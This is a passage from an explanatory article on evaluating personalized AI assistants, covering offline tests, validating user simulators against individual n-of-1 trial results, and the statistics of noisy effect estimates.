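This makes offline tests a good way to find failures before a trial. In an afternoon, a developer can check thousands of requests for wrong answers, irrelevant personal details and suggestions that contradict the request, then repeat the check after every update. The developer can also compare fixes. In PRISK, telling Claude Haiku 4.5 to first consider whether the personal information was necessary raised its score for avoiding irrelevant references from 15.6 to 91.0. The share of useful options it included rose only from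 30.6 to 38.9 percent, so that problem needed a different fix.

Clear errors are reason enough to fix an assistant before anyone uses it. Their absence is a reason to start a trial but isn't evidence that users will benefit.

### Validating a simulator one person at a time

A developer who wants to replace some human trials with simulated users first has to show that the simulation predicts individual results. Existing checks on simulators can miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged a simulator in ten ways, for example by changing the user's goal or telling the simulated user to accept broken work. Methods from three earlier studies detected only five or six of these faults, while the researchers' own method detected all ten. When they used it to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions, the simulator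 that ranked AI agents most accurately was not the one that best preserved individual users' goals and requirements.

For a personalized assistant, a validation could work as follows:

1. Run a blinded n-of-1 trial of the personalized and comparison versions with each of many real users.
2. Fix the simulator's model and prompt before looking at the results. Give it only information that was available before the trial.
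3. Have it predict the individual effect for each user, and compare the predictions with the measured effects.
4. Make the same comparison for two simpler predictions. One is the average effect for everybody. The other comes from simulating each user with somebody else's profile. If Ben's profile predicts Ana's result as well as her own does, the simulator knows something about the task but nothing about Ana.
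5. Damage the simulator on purpose, as Zhou and colleagues did, and check that its predictions get worse.
6. Repeat the test with new users and a feature that played no part in developing the simulator.

The measured effects contain noise, so even a perfect simulator won't match them exactly. In the earlier example of 100 users with eight pairs of days each, the estimates had a reliability of 0.53, so perfect predictions would correlate with the measured effects at √0.53 = 0.73. If a simulator's predictions correlate with the measured effects at 0.29, their correlation with the true effects is about 0.29/0.73 = 0.40.

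A correlation of 0.40 explains only 16 percent (0.40²) of the variation in true effects. The typical error was 1.8 minutes when every user was assumed to have the average effect. The simulator would reduce this to 1.7 minutes, whereas combining a user's own eight pairs with the average reduced it to 1.2. A developer could use such a simulator to decide which features to try first, but not to decide whether Ana should turn one on.

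An AI judge needs the same kind of validation, against the user's own results or later judgment rather than a third party's opinion. The developer has to validate judges and simulators separately for each kind of personalization, such as length or tone.
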